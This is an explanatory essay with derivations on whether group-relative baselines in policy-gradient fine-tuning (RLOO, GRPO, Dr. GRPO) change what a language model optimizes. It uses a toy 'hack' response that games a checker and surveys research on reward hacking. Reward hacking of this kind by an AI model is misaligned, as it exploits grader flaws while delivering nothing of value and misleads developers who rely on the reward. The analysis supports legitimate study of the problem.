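# Whether relative baselines change what policy-gradient fine-tuning of language models optimizes

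## How group-based fine-tuning turns rewards into updates

Reinforcement learning trains a system by grading its outputs. A grader gives each output a number, called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Developers apply it to language models after the models have learned to write by imitating large amounts of text. Sometimes the grader is a second model that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For mathematics and code, the grader is more often a program that checks the result.

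Several popular methods sample a group of responses to one prompt and subtract the group's average reward from the reward of each. Training then makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The subtraction is meant to make training less noisy, but because it scores each response relative to its group, the model might no longer be optimizing reward but something closer to outscoring the other responses. That could also be why trained models exploit flaws in their graders. Whether this is right depends on how the terms are defined and on some calculus.

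### Policy, reward and expected reward

A prompt $x$ is the text the model receives, and a response $y$ is the whole text it writes in return. The policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) still argues for treating the whole response as a single action, because the grader rewards only the finished text.

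Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward, and assume for now that it depends on the prompt and the response and on nothing else. The expected reward is the average reward of a response drawn from the current policy:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

With many prompts, one averages this quantity over the prompts too.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: an honest attempt, a poor attempt, and a hack, which games the checker and is worth nothing to the user. Suppose also that the checker scores the first two correctly.

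| Response | Probability | Reward from the checker | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Poor | 0.39 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hack | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0 |

The expected reward is 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.39 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.448.

The checker's number is a proxy reward, meaning the reward that the training program computes, which may differ from what the designers want. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", and for that reason prone to over-optimization. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the intended quality stays flat or falls. In the toy case, a policy that always produced the hack would have an expected reward of 1.0, the highest possible, and a true value of 0. This flaw is in the checker and doesn't depend on groups or baselines. Any method that fully maximized expected reward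 would end up with this policy.

### From a reward to an update

To raise $J$, one wants its gradient, the direction in parameter space along which it climbs fastest. The difficulty is that $J$ sums over every possible response, and a real model has far too many to list. A small identity gets around this. Since the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, one can replace $\nabla \pi$ by $\pi \nabla \log \pi$:

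$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is now an average over responses drawn from the policy, so a program can estimate it by sampling. It draws a response, multiplies the response's reward by the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which statisticians call the score, and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction. The score points in the direction that makes the sampled response more likely, and the reward scales the step.

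This is the REINFORCE update. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced it and showed that such updates follow, on average, the gradient of expected reward.

The toy case is small enough to compute the gradient exactly. Each response has one adjustable number, its logit, and a softmax turns the three logits into probabilities. The gradient of $J$ with respect to a response's logit is then $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - J)$, which is about +0.091 for the honest response, −0.097 for the poor one and +0.006 for the hack. A small step therefore moves probability mostly from the poor response to the honest one. The policy that maximizes proxy reward always produces the hack, but the hack's probability falls slightly at first because the honest response's logit rises much more than the hack's. The hack's probability starts to rise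 only when the poor response's probability is close to zero.

### Why sample several responses to one prompt

In practice, a training run estimates that gradient from samples. Suppose it draws a single response and gets the poor one. The reward of 0.2 is positive, so REINFORCE makes the poor response more likely. This step is mathematically valid, but individual steps are very noisy. Over many draws, the honest response comes up more often and its probability is raised more each time, so the poor one becomes less likely because probabilities must sum to one.

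The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, the reward one would expect anyway, from the reward $r$. The weight on the score becomes the advantage, $r - b$. With a baseline near 0.448, the poor response gets a weight of about −0.25, and training lowers its probability as soon as it is sampled. The baseline has been part of REINFORCE from the start. Lambert traces the method's name to Williams's formula "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", in which the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline.

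One possible baseline is a running average of all rewards so far. It takes little compute, but it mixes easy prompts with hard ones, and a reward of 0.5 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which early RLHF made famous, instead trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. The critic is usually about as large as the language model. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models that PPO has to hold in memory at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the critic and the reward model.

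The alternative is to sample a group of $K$ responses to the same prompt in one training step and compute the baseline from their rewards. $K$ is called the group size. This takes extra sampling time, as Ahmadian and colleagues point out, but it requires no critic, and the baseline always matches the prompt and the current policy.

This trick was in use before it was applied to language models. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, used it on a model that predicts solutions to the travelling salesman problem. Their slides for *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020) credit the baseline to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende. Ahmadian and colleagues brought it to RLHF in February 2024 as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), and reported that it beat PPO on all the datasets and models they tried. In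 the same month, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek later used at larger scale for its reasoning model R1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a simpler version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right").

### Three ways to compute an advantage

Let $r_1, \dots, r_K$ be the rewards in a group and $\bar r$ their mean. All three methods build their update around the same average,

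$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

and they differ in the advantage $A_i$.

RLOO compares each response with the mean of the other $K-1$, the leave-one-out baseline:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Dr. GRPO uses the group-mean baseline, which includes the response's own reward:

$$A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = r_i - \bar r.$$

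Original GRPO takes that difference and divides it by $s$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

RLOO and Dr. GRPO are closer than they look. A response's own reward makes up a share $1/K$ of the group mean, so including it shrinks the advantage by a fixed proportion:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = \frac{K}{K-1}\, A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}}.$$

The factor is 4/3 for a group of four and about 1.016 for a group of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*. It is the same for every response and every prompt, so a slightly different learning rate (the size of each step) compensates for it. Both advantages are centred-only, meaning that they subtract a group baseline from the reward without dividing the result. The standard deviation in GRPO differs from one group to the next, so a single change to the learning rate cannot compensate for it.

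Suppose that the toy policy produces a group of four: two honest responses, a poor one and the hack. The mean reward is 0.6.

| Response | Reward | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor | 0.2 | −0.53 | −0.40 | −1.41 |
| Hack | 1.0 | +0.53 | +0.40 | +1.41 |

The GRPO column uses the standard deviation that divides by $K$ (0.283). Dividing by $K-1$ instead would make the nonzero advantages ±1.22, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate. If all four rewards were equal, the centred advantages and the standard deviation would all be zero, so GRPO implementations add a small constant to the denominator.

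Besides subtracting a group average, original GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, which Dr. GRPO does not. It also penalizes drift away from a reference model and uses PPO's clipping rule, which matters once a run reuses old samples. *OR Else* treats the advantage estimate and the clipped loss as separable design choices. Separating them is useful here too, because a change in behaviour under GRPO could come from any of these parts.

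### Does a response now have to beat its siblings?

The entries in each of the three advantage columns sum to zero, so a larger weight on one response means a smaller total weight on the others. This holds for every group, because deviations from a mean sum to zero, and they still do after all are multiplied or divided by the same number.

The honest response always gets a reward of 0.6, but its advantage depends on the rest of its group, which can look odd. In the group above, its advantage is 0. Its Dr. GRPO advantage would be +0.3 beside three poor responses and −0.3 beside three hacks, and in the latter case training would make the honest response less likely. Descriptions of the method encourage readers to see the responses as competing. *DeepSeekMath* says the group comparison suits reward models, which are themselves trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. Lambert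 writes that in GRPO the advantage is "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers".

So does the model now learn to beat its siblings instead of earning reward? The question runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim concerns the expected update, which is the average update over all the groups the current policy could have produced. The honest response's weight depends on the other responses in its group, but those are sampled randomly, and algebra can show whether the variation averages out. If it does, each step still moves toward higher expected reward on average, even if the responses in a single group appear to compete.

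Another claim concerns the optimum, the policy that scores highest on the objective a method optimizes. In the toy case, the optimum for expected proxy reward is the policy that always hacks. If two methods have the same expected update at every policy, they optimize the same objective and have the same optimum. Methods with different expected updates can also share an optimum. For example, doubling every advantage changes the expected update but not the optimum. Proving that a method changes the expected update therefore doesn't prove that it favours a different final policy.

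A training run takes a limited number of steps on a limited number of samples, so two methods with the same expected update and optimum can still produce different models if one is noisier or takes larger steps. The toy hack appears in only about 4% of groups of four, and the exact gradient at first makes it rarer. Whether a given run learns the hack depends on chance, step size and the length of the run. If a run with a group baseline learns it and a run without one does not, the difference may matter a good deal to the developer, but it does not by itself show that the two runs were optimizing different things.

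## Why subtracting a group average leaves the expected gradient unchanged

RLOO's expected update is the gradient of expected reward, and Dr. GRPO's is the same gradient scaled down by a factor that depends only on the group size. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, starting from the fact that a policy's probabilities sum to one.

### The average score is zero

For any prompt $x$ and any setting of the parameters,

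$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 1.$$

The right-hand side stays at one however $\theta$ changes, so the gradient of the left-hand side is zero. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ turns each of them into a probability times a score:

$$0 = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

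Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over responses drawn from the policy. Each score points in the direction that makes its response more likely, but no parameter change can make every response more likely. The scores sum to zero when each is weighted by its response's probability.

The toy policy with three responses shows the cancellation. The score with respect to the honest response's logit is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 when the model samples the honest response and −0.6 when it samples either of the others. The average score is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0.

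Swapping the gradient and the sum requires mild conditions. *ViRA* (2026) proves the identity for a finite set of outputs, each with a positive probability that varies smoothly with the parameters. A language model with a length limit and a softmax over its tokens meets these conditions.

### Subtracting a number that ignores the response

Now subtract a fixed number $b$ from the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] - b\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \nabla_\theta J - 0.$$

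The size of $b$ doesn't affect the expected gradient. Adding 100 to every reward adds a large term to the gradient estimate that favors each sampled response, but these terms average to zero. The expected reward rises by 100 for every policy, so its gradient stays the same.

The baseline $b$ can also be random, provided that it is conditionally independent of the response given the prompt. This means that once the prompt is known, learning which response the model wrote gives no information about $b$. Williams made this condition part of the definition of REINFORCE. He proved that for every baseline that meets it, the average update equals the learning rate times the gradient when all parameters share one learning rate. A running average of past rewards meets the condition as long as it is computed without the current output and the current reward.

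*Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2004) connected this to an older statistical technique, the control variate. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity, one subtracts a second quantity whose average is known, estimates the average of the difference, and adds the known average back. If the two quantities rise and fall together, the difference is less noisy. A baseline is a control variate in which the second quantity is $b$ times the score. Because that quantity averages zero, nothing needs to be added back, and one can choose $b$ purely to reduce noise.

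### The mean of the other responses

Write $b_i$ for the leave-one-out baseline of response $i$. It changes from group to group, and within a group it differs from one response to the next. But $y_i$ plays no part in computing it, and that is all the proof needs. Hold the siblings fixed, so that $b_i$ is just a number, and average over $y_i$ first:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{siblings}}\Big[\, b_i \sum_{y_i} \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{siblings}}\big[\, b_i \cdot 0 \,\big] = 0.$$

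The inner sum is the average score again. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the proof in this form. Each of the $K$ terms in the RLOO update therefore averages to $\nabla_\theta J$, and so does their mean:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i^{\text{RLOO}}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\Big] = \nabla_\theta J(\theta).$$

This explains why the honest response's advantage can be positive or negative depending on its siblings. A sibling's reward averages 0.448, the expected reward, so the honest response's leave-one-out advantage averages 0.6 − 0.448 = 0.152 over all the groups in which it could appear. Subtracting the expected reward directly would give the same value.

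Kool and colleagues noted in 2019 that the other samples for the same input give an unbiased baseline, meaning that subtracting it doesn't change the expected gradient. Much the same argument applies in more complicated settings. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), a model can hand parts of a task to copies of itself, so each attempt is a tree of trajectories. The baseline for anything in one tree comes from the final rewards of the other trees. Because the program samples the trees independently, the term that the baseline adds to the gradient estimate again averages to zero.

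The proof also doesn't require $b_i$ to be a mean. Using the median or maximum of the siblings' rewards would also leave the expected gradient unchanged. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives a critic information that the policy never receives. In one experiment, the critic is given the other three responses in the group and their rewards. In another, it is given the completed grid of the Sudoku that the policy is solving. Neither input biases the gradient, because neither depends on what the policy writes next. The critic must not be given the scored response's own reward or the tokens still to come.

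### The mean of the whole group

Dr. GRPO breaks that rule, since the group mean $\bar r$ includes $r_i$. The only damage is the fixed factor between the two advantages, as a line of algebra confirms:

$$r_i - \bar r = r_i - \frac{r_i + (K-1)\, b_i}{K} = \frac{K-1}{K}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

The expected update is therefore $\frac{K-1}{K} \nabla_\theta J$, which has the same direction as the true gradient and is a little shorter.

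*DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to write fast GPU code, derives the factor by expanding the group mean into its $K$ rewards. The siblings' rewards contribute zero, by the argument above, so only the response's own share, $r_i/K$, remains. Since $r_i$ times the response's own score averages to the full gradient, subtracting this share removes $1/K$ of it. With $K = 1$, the baseline would be the response's own reward and the whole gradient would be zero.

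Papers disagree on whether to call this estimate biased. Liu and colleagues describe the group-mean estimate as biased, while Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, say that centring without further division yields an unbiased leave-one-out estimator. Strictly, Liu and colleagues are right, because the average of the estimate isn't $\nabla_\theta J$. But that average still points in the same direction as $\nabla_\theta J$, which the term "biased gradient" obscures. As *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes, practitioners absorb the factor into the learning rate, and some optimizers rescale their steps enough to absorb it automatically.

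Liu and colleagues also argue that the group mean penalizes rare successes, because a rare high reward raises the baseline it is measured against. Compared with leave-one-out, the group mean does shrink a success's advantage, but it shrinks the failures' advantages in the same proportion. Suppose one response in eight succeeds, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure. The success's advantage is 1 with leave-one-out and 7/8 with the group mean, while each failure's advantage is −1/7 with leave-one-out and −1/8 with the group mean. Under both baselines, the success's advantage is seven times as large in magnitude as each failure's.

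Their other concern is better founded. In their setting, the model revises its code over several turns, and some attempts drop out before the last one, so the number of valid responses varies. Subtracting the group mean scales the expected gradient by 15/16 when 16 responses remain and by 1/2 when two remain. No single learning rate can correct for both, so the group mean gives less weight to turns with fewer remaining responses. Leave-one-out removes this effect because it excludes each response from its own baseline.

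### Checking the result by enumeration

In a small example, we can list every possible group. Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, with reward 1, and one wrong answer, with reward 0. A single logit controls the probability $p$ of the correct answer, which is currently 0.3. The expected reward is $p$, and its derivative with respect to the logit is $p(1-p) = 0.21$. The score is $1 - p = 0.7$ for the correct answer and $-p = -0.3$ for the wrong one.

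With $K = 2$ there are three kinds of group. The last three columns give the update that each would produce.

| Group | Probability | No baseline | Leave-one-out | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| One correct, one wrong | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both wrong | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.21** | **0.21** | **0.105** |

In the mixed group, for example, the leave-one-out advantages are +1 and −1, and the update is ½ × (1 × 0.7 + (−1) × (−0.3)) = 0.5. Mixed groups occur 42% of the time, so the expected update is 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21. Subtracting the group mean instead halves both advantages, which halves the expected update.

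The leave-one-out baseline changes the update in two of the three kinds of group, but the average update across groups stays the same. For example, two correct answers produce the largest update without the baseline and no update with it.

The same check works for any group size. In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) express the advantages for 0/1 rewards in terms of $\hat p$, the fraction of correct answers in the group. In the one-logit example, their formulas make the group-mean update $\hat p (1 - \hat p)$. This is the variance of the group's $K$ rewards, computed by dividing by $K$, and on average it is $(K-1)/K$ times the true variance. Dividing by $K - 1$ instead corrects this, and the leave-one-out baseline makes the same correction. For $p = 0.3$, the group-mean update averages 0.184 with eight responses and 0.207 with 64,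 while the leave-one-out update averages 0.21 at every group size.

### Why the optimum stays the same

The proof does not depend on the value of $\theta$, so the result holds at every policy. If the two updates agreed only at the starting policy, training could begin in the same direction and end up somewhere else. Two functions with the same gradient everywhere differ only by a constant, so a method whose expected update is $\nabla_\theta J$ at every policy optimizes $J$, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the policy.

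With the group mean as the baseline, the expected update is the gradient of $\frac{K-1}{K} J$. When $K$ is at least two, the factor $\frac{K-1}{K}$ is positive, so this function ranks policies in the same order as $J$ and has the same stationary points, where the expected update is zero.

In the toy case, the policy that always hacks is optimal with or without a baseline, so subtracting the average neither creates nor removes the incentive to hack.

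A method that only subtracts the group average from rewards has no stationary points that plain REINFORCE lacks. Training with either method may still fail to reach their shared optimum, because a real network may have stationary points where the policy is far worse than the best one.

This also explains why the baseline can differ between prompts. The full objective averages the expected reward over prompts, and the response probabilities sum to one for each prompt separately. Subtracting 0.9 from the rewards on an easy prompt and 0.1 from those on a hard one therefore leaves each prompt's expected gradient unchanged, along with the average of the two. This doesn't tilt training toward the hard prompt, even though its rewards are reduced by less, because the model doesn't choose its prompts and so can't collect more reward by moving from one to the other. Multiplying the rewards by 0.9 on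 one prompt and 0.1 on the other would change the objective, because improvements on the first prompt would then count for more.

Greensmith and colleagues proved the result for any baseline that is a function of the state, the situation in which the system acts. For a language model that writes token by token, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, which is why PPO's critic can revise its prediction in the middle of a response. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that if the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, even a poorly trained critic only adds noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

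### The four premises

The proof relied on four premises:

1. A response's reward depends on that response alone (given the prompt), and the responses in a group are sampled independently.
2. The samples come from the current policy.
3. The advantage is linear in the rewards: it adds and subtracts them with fixed weights.
4. No group is dropped or reweighted.

Premise 1 let the proof hold the siblings' rewards fixed while $y_i$ varied, and both halves of it matter. If the sampler never drew the same response twice, every group in the two-answer example would contain one correct and one wrong answer, and the leave-one-out update would always be 0.5 instead of averaging 0.21. With a single logit only the size of the update is wrong, but with more responses the direction can be wrong too. Kool and colleagues wanted to sample this way because duplicates waste computation, and they had to add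 importance weights to correct for the dependence. Their follow-up, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020), derives an unbiased estimator for such samples.

The responses only need to be independent given whatever they share, such as the prompt. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) proves both results, the exact gradient for leave-one-out and the shrunken one for the group mean, for agents whose attempts are independent given a common schedule. It also assumes that the reward function doesn't depend directly on $\theta$. If it did, the gradient of $J$ would have an additional term that the REINFORCE update leaves out.

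Premise 2 ensures that the probabilities in the average match the ones in the score. The sum $\sum_y \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ reduces to the gradient of one, which is zero, only if both factors use the same policy. If the samples come from an older version of the model, the average score is generally not zero, and even a constant baseline can shift the expected update.

Premise 3 allowed the proof to split the advantage into a reward and a baseline and average them separately, but it is slightly stronger than necessary. The siblings' rewards can enter the advantage in any way, as the median example showed, as long as the response's own reward enters only with a fixed weight.

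Premise 4 concerns the outer average, which weights each group by how often the policy produces it. The 0.21 in the table depends on the group probabilities 0.09, 0.42 and 0.49. A training program that skips some groups or counts others more heavily uses different weights.

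## Whether scores that sum to zero make responses compete

The argument that group baselines cause reward hacking starts from a true observation about advantages. (The numbers that sum to zero are the advantages, not the scores $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ that they multiply.) Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The advantages in each group sum to zero.
2. So a response gains only if others in its group lose.
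3. So training teaches the model to outdo its siblings instead of earning reward.
4. So the model turns to exploits, because exploits beat honest work.

The blogger kalomaze argues for part of this in *Why does GRPO work?*, stressing that the advantage is "relative to performance of other attempts in the group". In the post's example, training favors a response that earns 0.5 over three that earn 0.1. But kalomaze concludes that repeating this comparison will "naturally hill climb your desired metric", which contradicts the third step.

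*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) describes a case closer to real competition. With groups of two, original GRPO reduces to pairwise comparison, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the better response +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap between their rewards. This does reward a response for beating the other, but that effect comes from the division. Without it, the advantages are plus and minus half the gap, so the size of the gap still matters.

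Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe responses as competing most directly in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, but they prove their result for rewards computed from the whole group, such as bonuses for diversity. They agree that for ordinary rewards, subtracting the siblings' mean does not change the expected update.

*EFRame* (2025) attributes a form of reward hacking to relative comparison. Its appendix considers a reward that combines correctness with extras such as length. If every response in a group is wrong, only the extras differ, so a wrong response can get a positive advantage just for being short. The appendix therefore recommends 0/1 rewards where possible. However, a reward that is higher for short wrong answers than for long ones already trains the model to shorten its wrong answers, with or without a group. Normalization strengthens this effect.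 If correctness adds 1 to the reward and brevity adds 0.1, a group of two short and two long wrong answers has centred advantages of ±0.05, and dividing by the standard deviation raises them to ±1.

### Outscoring siblings that a response cannot affect

Suppose the toy policy produces three honest responses and one hack. The mean reward is 0.7, so with the group-mean baseline each honest response gets an advantage of −0.1 and the hack gets +0.3. A step on this group lowers the honest response's logit and raises the hack's. If every group were like this, the third step of the argument would be hard to deny.

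In a group of four, an honest response appears alongside at least one hack only about 3% of the time. Its leave-one-out advantage averages −0.030 in those groups and +0.158 in the rest, which gives the overall average of 0.152 found earlier.

The chance of having a hack for a sibling therefore lowers the honest response's expected advantage by about 0.006. It lowers the expected advantage of the poor response and the hack by exactly the same amount, because the sampler draws siblings without regard to the response being scored. Subtracting the same number from the advantage of every possible response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the gradient averaged over groups is exactly the gradient of the proxy reward.

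Gao and colleagues describe a game in which each response's payoff is its reward minus the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. These payoffs sum to zero, but when each reward depends only on its own response, changing a response can increase its payoff only by increasing its reward. Similarly, an archer who can't affect anyone else's score should aim the same way whether the goal is to win by as many points as possible or to score as many points as possible.

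The fourth step fails for a different reason. If a method really did maximize the number of siblings beaten, its best policy would always hack, because the hack's reward of 1.0 beats the honest response's 0.6. The best policy for expected reward would also always hack. If the checker gave the hack 0 instead, both objectives would favor the honest response. An exploit outscores an honest response only when the checker rewards it too highly, and then training favors the exploit whether or not responses compete.

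The zero sum also cannot explain why one group method leads to more reward hacking than another. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports substantially more hacking under RLOO than under GRPO, even though the advantages sum to zero in both.

### Rivalry without a baseline

Responses do compete in one sense, but they would do so without any group. To see this, it helps to derive the formula for the toy policy's exact gradient, writing $z_j$ for the logit of response $y_j$. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the score when the model samples response $y_i$:

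$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y_i)}{\partial z_j} = \mathbf{1}[i = j] - \pi(y_j),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is one if $i$ and $j$ are the same response and zero otherwise. Now multiply by the raw reward, with no baseline, and average over the policy:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j} = \sum_i \pi(y_i)\, r(y_i)\, \big(\mathbf{1}[i = j] - \pi(y_j)\big) = \pi(y_j)\, r(y_j) - \pi(y_j) \sum_i \pi(y_i)\, r(y_i) = \pi(y_j)\,\big(r(y_j) - J\big).$$

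The expected reward $J$ appears in the result like a subtracted baseline, but it comes from the $-\pi(y_j)$ term in the score. Each time the model samples and rewards any response, this term pushes $z_j$ down a little, and these pushes average $\pi(y_j) J$.

| Response | Probability | Reward minus expected reward | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | +0.152 | +0.0912 |
| Poor | 0.39 | −0.248 | −0.0967 |
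| Hack | 0.01 | +0.552 | +0.0055 |

The last column sums to zero. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* points out that each single-sample update also changes the logits relative to one another without changing their sum. So even plain REINFORCE, which doesn't compare responses to the same prompt, raises the probabilities of some responses and lowers those of others, since the probabilities must sum to one.

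*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same kind of gradient. It argues that trained policies tend to concentrate on a few outcomes because of the expected-reward objective itself.

Biologists use a similar equation, the replicator equation, to model types competing within a population. A type's share grows at a rate equal to the share times the difference between the type's fitness and the population average. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that gradient ascent on softmax logits closely resembles this equation but doesn't quite match it. Natural gradient ascent, which measures a step's size by how much it changes the probabilities, does match it. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) bases a learning rule on the same connection.

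The toy hack's probability rises from the first step under the replicator equation, at a rate of 0.01 × 0.552, but falls at first under ordinary gradient ascent, as noted earlier. Neither calculation involves a group, so how soon a hack spreads can depend on how the optimizer measures its steps.

The exact gradient can also start to lower the honest response's logit while raising the hack's. Suppose training has brought the policy to 98% honest, 1% poor and 1% hack. The expected reward is then 0.6, so the gradient on the honest response's logit is zero, while the gradient on the hack's logit is +0.004. If expected reward rises any further, the honest response falls below average and the exact gradient begins to lower its logit. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes a similar sequence under group-relative updates, in which, once the likely tokens have stabilized,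 prolonged training can shift toward tokens that start out unlikely but earn high rewards.

A real network's responses share parameters, so a step that favors one may favor others too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes this case, again without groups, baselines or sampling noise. Its checker gives a reward of 1 to every correct response and to some wrong ones, called hacks, and 0 to the rest. The checker accepts a response with probability $p$, and a share $q$ of the accepted responses are hacks. The expected proxy reward is then $p$, and the probability of a correct response is $p(1-q)$.

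Following the exact gradient in continuous time, $p$ never falls. Correctness, however, falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots are rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift toward hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

Moya and colleagues identify two mechanisms that can increase the share of hacks. First, hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so that share can grow faster as it gets larger. The second mechanism, which they call leakage, occurs when the direction that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct ones. Leakage can also be negative, and strong enough negative leakage reverses the growth.

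### The opposite claim, that a zero sum prevents hacking

In *ERPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the same zero sum protects against hacking. Their method gives each token its own advantage, based partly on the model's uncertainty at that point in the response, and then normalizes these advantages within the group to have mean zero and variance one. They argue that the model can't collect extra advantage overall by inflating its uncertainty, because a gain at one token "must be exactly offset by a decrease elsewhere in the same group", so the model can only reallocate credit.

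But whether training reinforces hacking depends on which responses get credit. In the earlier group of two honest responses, one poor response and one hack, the update moves probability toward the hack even though the advantages sum to zero, with or without normalization.

The constraint also applies to each group separately, so it doesn't limit how much a policy can change over many steps. A policy can raise its expected proxy reward from 0.448 to nearly 1.0 by learning to hack, even though the advantages sum to zero in every group. The mean that the program subtracts rises with the policy's rewards.

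*ERPO* has another safeguard that could do more. The sign of the whole response's advantage determines whether a token's signal counts for or against that token, so a confident step toward a wrong answer doesn't earn credit for being confident. But if the grader accepts a hack and gives it an above-average reward, the same rule reinforces the hack's tokens. The experiments compare ERPO with GRPO on accuracy, response length and training stability in mathematics problems, so they don't test the claim about hacking.

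Moya and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, no correction based only on the record of a training run can guarantee fewer hacks without making correct responses less likely. The record contains prompts, responses, the checker's rewards, and whatever a program can compute from these and the policy, including probabilities, gradients, group means, standard deviations and token uncertainties. It has the same distribution whichever of the accepted responses are really correct, so a correction that suppresses hacks under one assignment of correctness suppresses correct answers under another. A guarantee would require further information about correctness, such as audits of some accepted responses.

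### What an inflated reward does to its siblings

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, do use further information, a second score for each response. They also argue that group baselines amplify reward hacking because an unreliable high reward raises the group's mean and spread, which changes the other responses' advantages. They write that reducing the suspicious response's own advantage afterwards "does not undo the advantages already assigned to the other rollouts" (sampled responses).

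Their example is a group in which one response gets a spurious reward and all the others get zero. With eight responses, original GRPO gives each of the seven unrewarded responses an advantage of $-1/\sqrt{7}$, or about −0.38, regardless of how large the spurious reward is. Multiplying the rewarded response's advantage by a small weight does not change the other seven advantages.

This is right about the single group, but with centred-only advantages and no such weighting, the effect averages out. If one response in a group is a hack, the others are still independent draws from the policy, so the higher baseline multiplies scores that average to zero. The hack spreads because of its own reward, and lowering the other responses' advantages doesn't reinforce it further in the expected update.

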